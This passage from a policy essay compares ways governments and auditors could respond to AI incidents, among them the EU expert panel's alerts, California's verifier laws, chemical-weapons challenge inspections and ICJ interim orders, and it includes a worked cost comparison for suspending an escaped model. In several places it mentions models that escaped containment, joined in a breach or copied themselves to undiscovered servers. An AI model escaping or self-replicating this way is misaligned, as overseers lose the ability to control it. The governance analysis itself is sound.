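The developer knows the most about whether a trigger has been met, but also has the strongest incentive to say it hasn't. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a compromise between using that knowledge and guarding against that incentive. Because companies hold much of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Checking takes staff, and Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its new powers began in August.

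Independent experts are also hard to find, because developers want to hire the people who can classify AI incidents. By the time Carnegie published the report, one of its writers had moved to California's emergency office, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI. These moves were not improper, but a law that required experts with no past or future ties to the industry would leave few to choose from.

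### The EU's panel of experts

In the EU, a scientific panel of outside experts can formally raise an alarm by issuing a "qualified alert". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the panel up to 60 members, who serve two-year terms and may not have a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence. The Commission appointed all 60 on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Issuing an alert takes a simple majority, or 31 members.

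Under Article 90 of the AI Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the panel can issue an alert even if nobody has been hurt. It needs only "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Once the alert is "complete", the AI Office has two weeks to start using its powers or close the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), though it can ask for more information before it decides. The panel therefore gets an answer, but the Commission can still choose not to act.

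The panel also has little direct access to information. To get documents from a company, a member working on a task needs the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office can still refuse the request. Members may prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation provides pay only for work the AI Office has requested. An expert with a full-time job would therefore have to write the alert unpaid and then persuade 30 colleagues to support it.

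The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the panel's main contribution so far, which was to suggest questions for the AI Office to send OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. The panel did this after a special meeting on 9 October, 80 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert. The panel was only seven weeks old at the time of the disclosure and did not meet in person until 23 November, so the delay is weak evidence of how quickly it will act next time.

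### Auditors and who pays them

California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for private "independent verification organizations" that assess the risks of AI systems. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows a verifier to charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also set out how it would suspend a verifier, for instance over a conflict of interest.

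Developers don't have to hire a verifier. If a company that does is later sued, it can cite the audit in court, where it will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives companies some reason to buy an audit, but also a clear incentive to choose the most lenient verifier on the list. The state could remove that incentive by assigning verifiers at random.

A companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register from 2029 if they check compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they may not negotiate for a job with the company they are auditing during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards.

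An investigator can depend on a company for tools as well as money. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, and METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. METR could hardly have read so many logs by hand. But when an investigator's main tool comes from the company under investigation, the company can cut off access, and the investigator might miss whatever the tool is bad at noticing.

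*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for private auditors because public disclosure can't settle whether safeguards work. Many of the details should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret, but an auditor can read them and publish only a conclusion. That would help a good deal in a classification dispute if the auditor had someone to report a bad conclusion to. SB 813, unlike the federal FRONTIER Act, does not require a verifier to warn the government about a dangerous model. GovAI notes that the EU's reporting rules don't require an independent outside investigation after an incident.

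### An inspection that one country can demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a single government start the response. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The accuser sends a request to the treaty organization's director-general and to its Executive Council, which has 41 member states. The request names the site, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion.
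2. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. This takes three quarters of all its members, or 31 votes, and they must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The accuser and the accused can't vote.
3. The accused government gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. Within 12 hours of their arrival, it must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
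4. The inspectors must get inside the perimeter within 108 hours of landing. The host may cover equipment, log off computers and limit them to rooms chosen at random, but it must then try to answer the suspicion in some other way.
5. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. The final report follows within 30 days of the inspectors' return.
6. The Council decides whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right. It can consider making an abusive accuser pay some of the cost.

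If 11 council members abstain or can't be reached in time, a block fails and the inspection goes ahead. The nuclear test-ban treaty has the opposite default. At least 30 of 51 council members must approve an on-site inspection, so 22 abstentions would stop one. The treaty has not entered into force, and this rule has never been used.

Nobody has tried the chemical rule either. In nearly 30 years no government has requested a challenge inspection.

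The threat of inspection may have deterred some countries from cheating, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran of violating the Convention and has not demanded an inspection of either. A government in that position has several reasons to hold back. It may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and the accused can retaliate with a demand of its own. Worst of all, the inspectors may find nothing, either because the intelligence was wrong or because the host spent those first days cleaning a laboratory, and the accused then has an official report in its favor.

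Governments also have gentler options. After the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, Britain invited inspectors to Britain to confirm what the substance was, rather than asking to search a Russian site. In 2021, 45 countries used the treaty's procedure for written questions to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

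The lack of any past inspection request under the treaty probably now deters parties from making one, because the first would look like a grave accusation however it was worded. An AI treaty could avoid this by making inspections routine. If each party had to inspect two of the others' data centers every year, it could choose a suspicious one without accusing anyone.

### Orders that come before judgment

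The International Court of Justice can order "provisional measures" before it rules on a claim. It may do so if it appears to have jurisdiction, the rights at stake are plausible, the measures would protect those rights, and there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm before the final judgment. The Court held in 2001 that these orders are binding.

On 11 November 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over the treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Myanmar's army had driven more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh two years earlier. The Gambia had suffered no injury of its own, but the International Court of Justice accepted that any party to the Convention may sue to enforce it.

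Myanmar argued that the Court could not act without first finding a plausible case of genocidal intent, the element that had held up so many officials in earlier crises. The judges declined to decide about intent at that stage. On 23 January 2020, 73 days after the suit began, they unanimously ordered Myanmar to:

- take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts against the Rohingya
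- ensure that its army, and any armed groups it directed or supported, committed none
- preserve evidence
- report to the Court after four months and then every six months

The low standard of proof was reasonable because the order placed little burden on Myanmar. Myanmar had no right to commit genocide or destroy evidence, so if the accusation was false, it lost only the time it spent writing the reports.

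The order achieved less than its supporters hoped. In April 2020 Myanmar's president told officials not to commit genocide and to keep evidence, and the government began sending its reports. But the Rohingya still could not move freely or obtain full citizenship. The army seized power in February 2021, and in 2024 many more Rohingya died in fighting between the army and the Arakan Army, a rebel force that the Court cannot bind. The Court did not hear the main case until January 2026. Violence might have been worse without the order, but nobody can show that it would have been.

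Part of the trouble was that outsiders could not check compliance. The Gambia had asked the Court to order Myanmar to admit UN investigators, but the judges thought this unnecessary, and Myanmar's own reports stayed confidential. An interim order to an AI developer would work better if it named things an inspector could check, such as a set of logs or a disconnected server, and required an inspection.

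### Rules for the time in between

The burden of proof determines who wins when the evidence is unclear. In an AI dispute the developer holds most of the evidence, so if the regulator has to prove everything, a company benefits from keeping poor logs. A law could let the regulator take mild action on reasonable suspicion, then require the developer to show that the event doesn't meet the trigger. If the developer can't produce the logs, the law could presume that the trigger has been met. This would sometimes be unfair to a company whose logging failed innocently, which is a good reason to attach only mild consequences to the presumption.

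Rules also need to specify what happens if nobody objects to a decision. The EU's rules for AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, already do. Under *Article 79*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company has at most 15 working days to fix a risky system that a national authority finds in breach of the rules. If it doesn't, the authority must provisionally restrict the system or take it off the national market, and notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. For practices that the Act bans outright, the objection period is 30 days.

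An objection sends the matter to the Commission for consultation, according to Springlex's *Article 81 Union safeguard procedure*. If the Commission upholds the measure, every member state must restrict the system; if it rejects the measure, the first country must withdraw the measure, according to the text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website. One country can therefore act alone and immediately, before any objections are resolved.

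Three months would be far too long for an escaped model, but the order of events is right. Under SB 53, by contrast, the developer's own judgment stands if no one says otherwise. A better rule would set a deadline for classifying the event, perhaps ten days from the first notice of a possible incident, and treat it as reportable if nobody had decided by then.

Measures taken during those ten days should place little burden on the developer and be easy to undo. The developer could save its logs, stop making new copies of the model, cut the model's internet access and let an inspector watch. It could also postpone any planned release of the weights, since a release can't be undone.

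Someone other than the official who imposed the step should review it and state which element of the trigger was met or missing. The WHO's emergency committees often failed to do this. The step also needs an end date. When a US federal judge issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, it normally lasts no more than 14 days, and the judge needs good cause to extend it. The same limit here would prevent a step from staying in force because an official forgot to lift it. It would also reward a developer for stalling until day 14, so days when the developer is withholding documents should not count toward the limit.

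### One alarm under three procedures

Suppose two countries have agreed that any model that escapes its developer's control must be suspended. Country A's security service sees a model from a company in Country B running on servers the company doesn't own. The company says it rented them for an authorized test. Under every procedure, an inquiry takes 20 days and costs $1 million.

In an example with invented numbers, a suspension costs the company $5 million a day and the light steps cost it $200,000 a day. If the model has escaped, it does $20 million of damage a day until the suspension without the light steps, which prevent 80% of that damage.

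| | Act only after agreement | Act unless blocked | Light steps, then review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to Country B | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| Time to block the response | None | 1 day | None |
| Starting the light steps | None | None | 1 day |
| Inquiry before suspension | 20 days | None (it follows the suspension) | 20 days |
| Negotiation between governments | 30 days | None | None |
| Carrying out the suspension | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
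| **Days until any restriction** | **52** | **3** | **2** |
| **Days until suspension** | **52** | **3** | **23** |
| Cost if the alarm is false | $1 million | $101 million | $5 million |
| Damage before suspension if it is real | $1,040 million | $60 million | $124 million |

If there is a 10% chance that the alarm is real, the expected loss is about $105 million if the countries must agree first, $97 million if they act unless blocked, and $17 million if they take light steps. Waiting for agreement is best only when the chance is below about 0.4%, and immediate suspension only when it is above 60%.

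The result depends heavily on whether the light steps work. If they prevented only 10% of the damage, perhaps because the model had already copied itself to servers nobody had found, immediate suspension would be better at any probability above about 21%. If the model could do all its damage in the first day, none of the three procedures would be fast enough, and only safeguards the developer had already installed would help.

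### Plans made before a crisis

Some researchers expect governments to agree on procedures like these only after a disaster, and want them drafted beforehand. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, proposes emergency powers that start automatically when a predefined condition is met. Governments could then demand data quickly, impose temporary restrictions on AI systems and open international crisis channels, within limits set by courts.

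They also want treaties drafted before a crisis. Their model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, which governments could adopt fairly quickly because a draft had existed for years. An AI treaty would be drafted in separate modules so that negotiators could choose the ones that fit the crisis.

Wilkinson and colleagues' account of COVID-19 shows how such a plan could fail. Governments disagreed about where the virus came from and which experts to believe, and each could blame somebody else, so a crisis that threatened everyone produced little lasting cooperation. They therefore recommend that allied countries prepare to investigate and attribute an AI crisis jointly. Disagreement could also delay their automatic powers, because a pre-defined condition saves time only if people accept that it has been met, and none of the emergency powers they list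 includes a way to settle a dispute about that.

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* reports on a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries in London in December 2025. Its recommendations include emergency powers with explicit activation thresholds, named leaders and regular drills. These recommendations drew notable support but were not a consensus. The report warns that confusion about who is in charge wastes time during a crisis. It leaves open whether a disclosure should lead to automatic consequences or only add to the evidence.

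The two proposals differ on the role of government AI safety institutes, which test models with the developers' permission. Chatham House would give them a formal role in crises. The Future Society's report says that enforcement powers would damage the friendly relations that get the institutes early access to models. It would leave enforcement to regulators, who would take technical advice from the institutes. That division works well under a discretionary trigger, but under an automatic one, the institute that classifies the event in effect orders the shutdown, and the developer will treat it as an enforcer. The institute would then need a legal right of access, since it could no longer count on the developer's permission.

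### Misuse by rivals

A government that could start an inspection alone might do so to slow a competitor's laboratory or study its methods. This worry is a large part of why no rule gives governments that power for AI. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty.

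The chemical treaty has several safeguards against this. A large majority can stop a frivolous request, the accuser may have to pay for an abusive one, and the host can hide what is irrelevant and turn away the accuser's observer. The treaty's history suggests that governments are more reluctant to accuse each other than the objection implies. But no government has ever made a request, so nobody knows whether the safeguards work. The methods of a leading AI laboratory are also worth far more to a rival than those of most chemical plants, so the temptation to abuse requests would be greater.

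A rival gains less from raising false alarms if the first step is light. In the example above, ten false alarms a year would cost the company about $1 billion in suspensions under "act unless blocked" but $40 million under light steps. A treaty could also limit each country to a few requests a year, so a government that used them all for harassment would have none left for a real emergency.

Protecting secrets is harder, because the secret is often what inspectors need to examine. Inspectors could run tests on the developer's machines without copying the weights, and a neutral inspector could check that the company had removed only irrelevant material from the logs. Even then, the accused government might reject the accuser's right to ask, as Russia and China did over the sanctions on Iran. A rule that requires everyone's agreement avoids all these problems, but it lets the country whose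 model escaped withhold its agreement.
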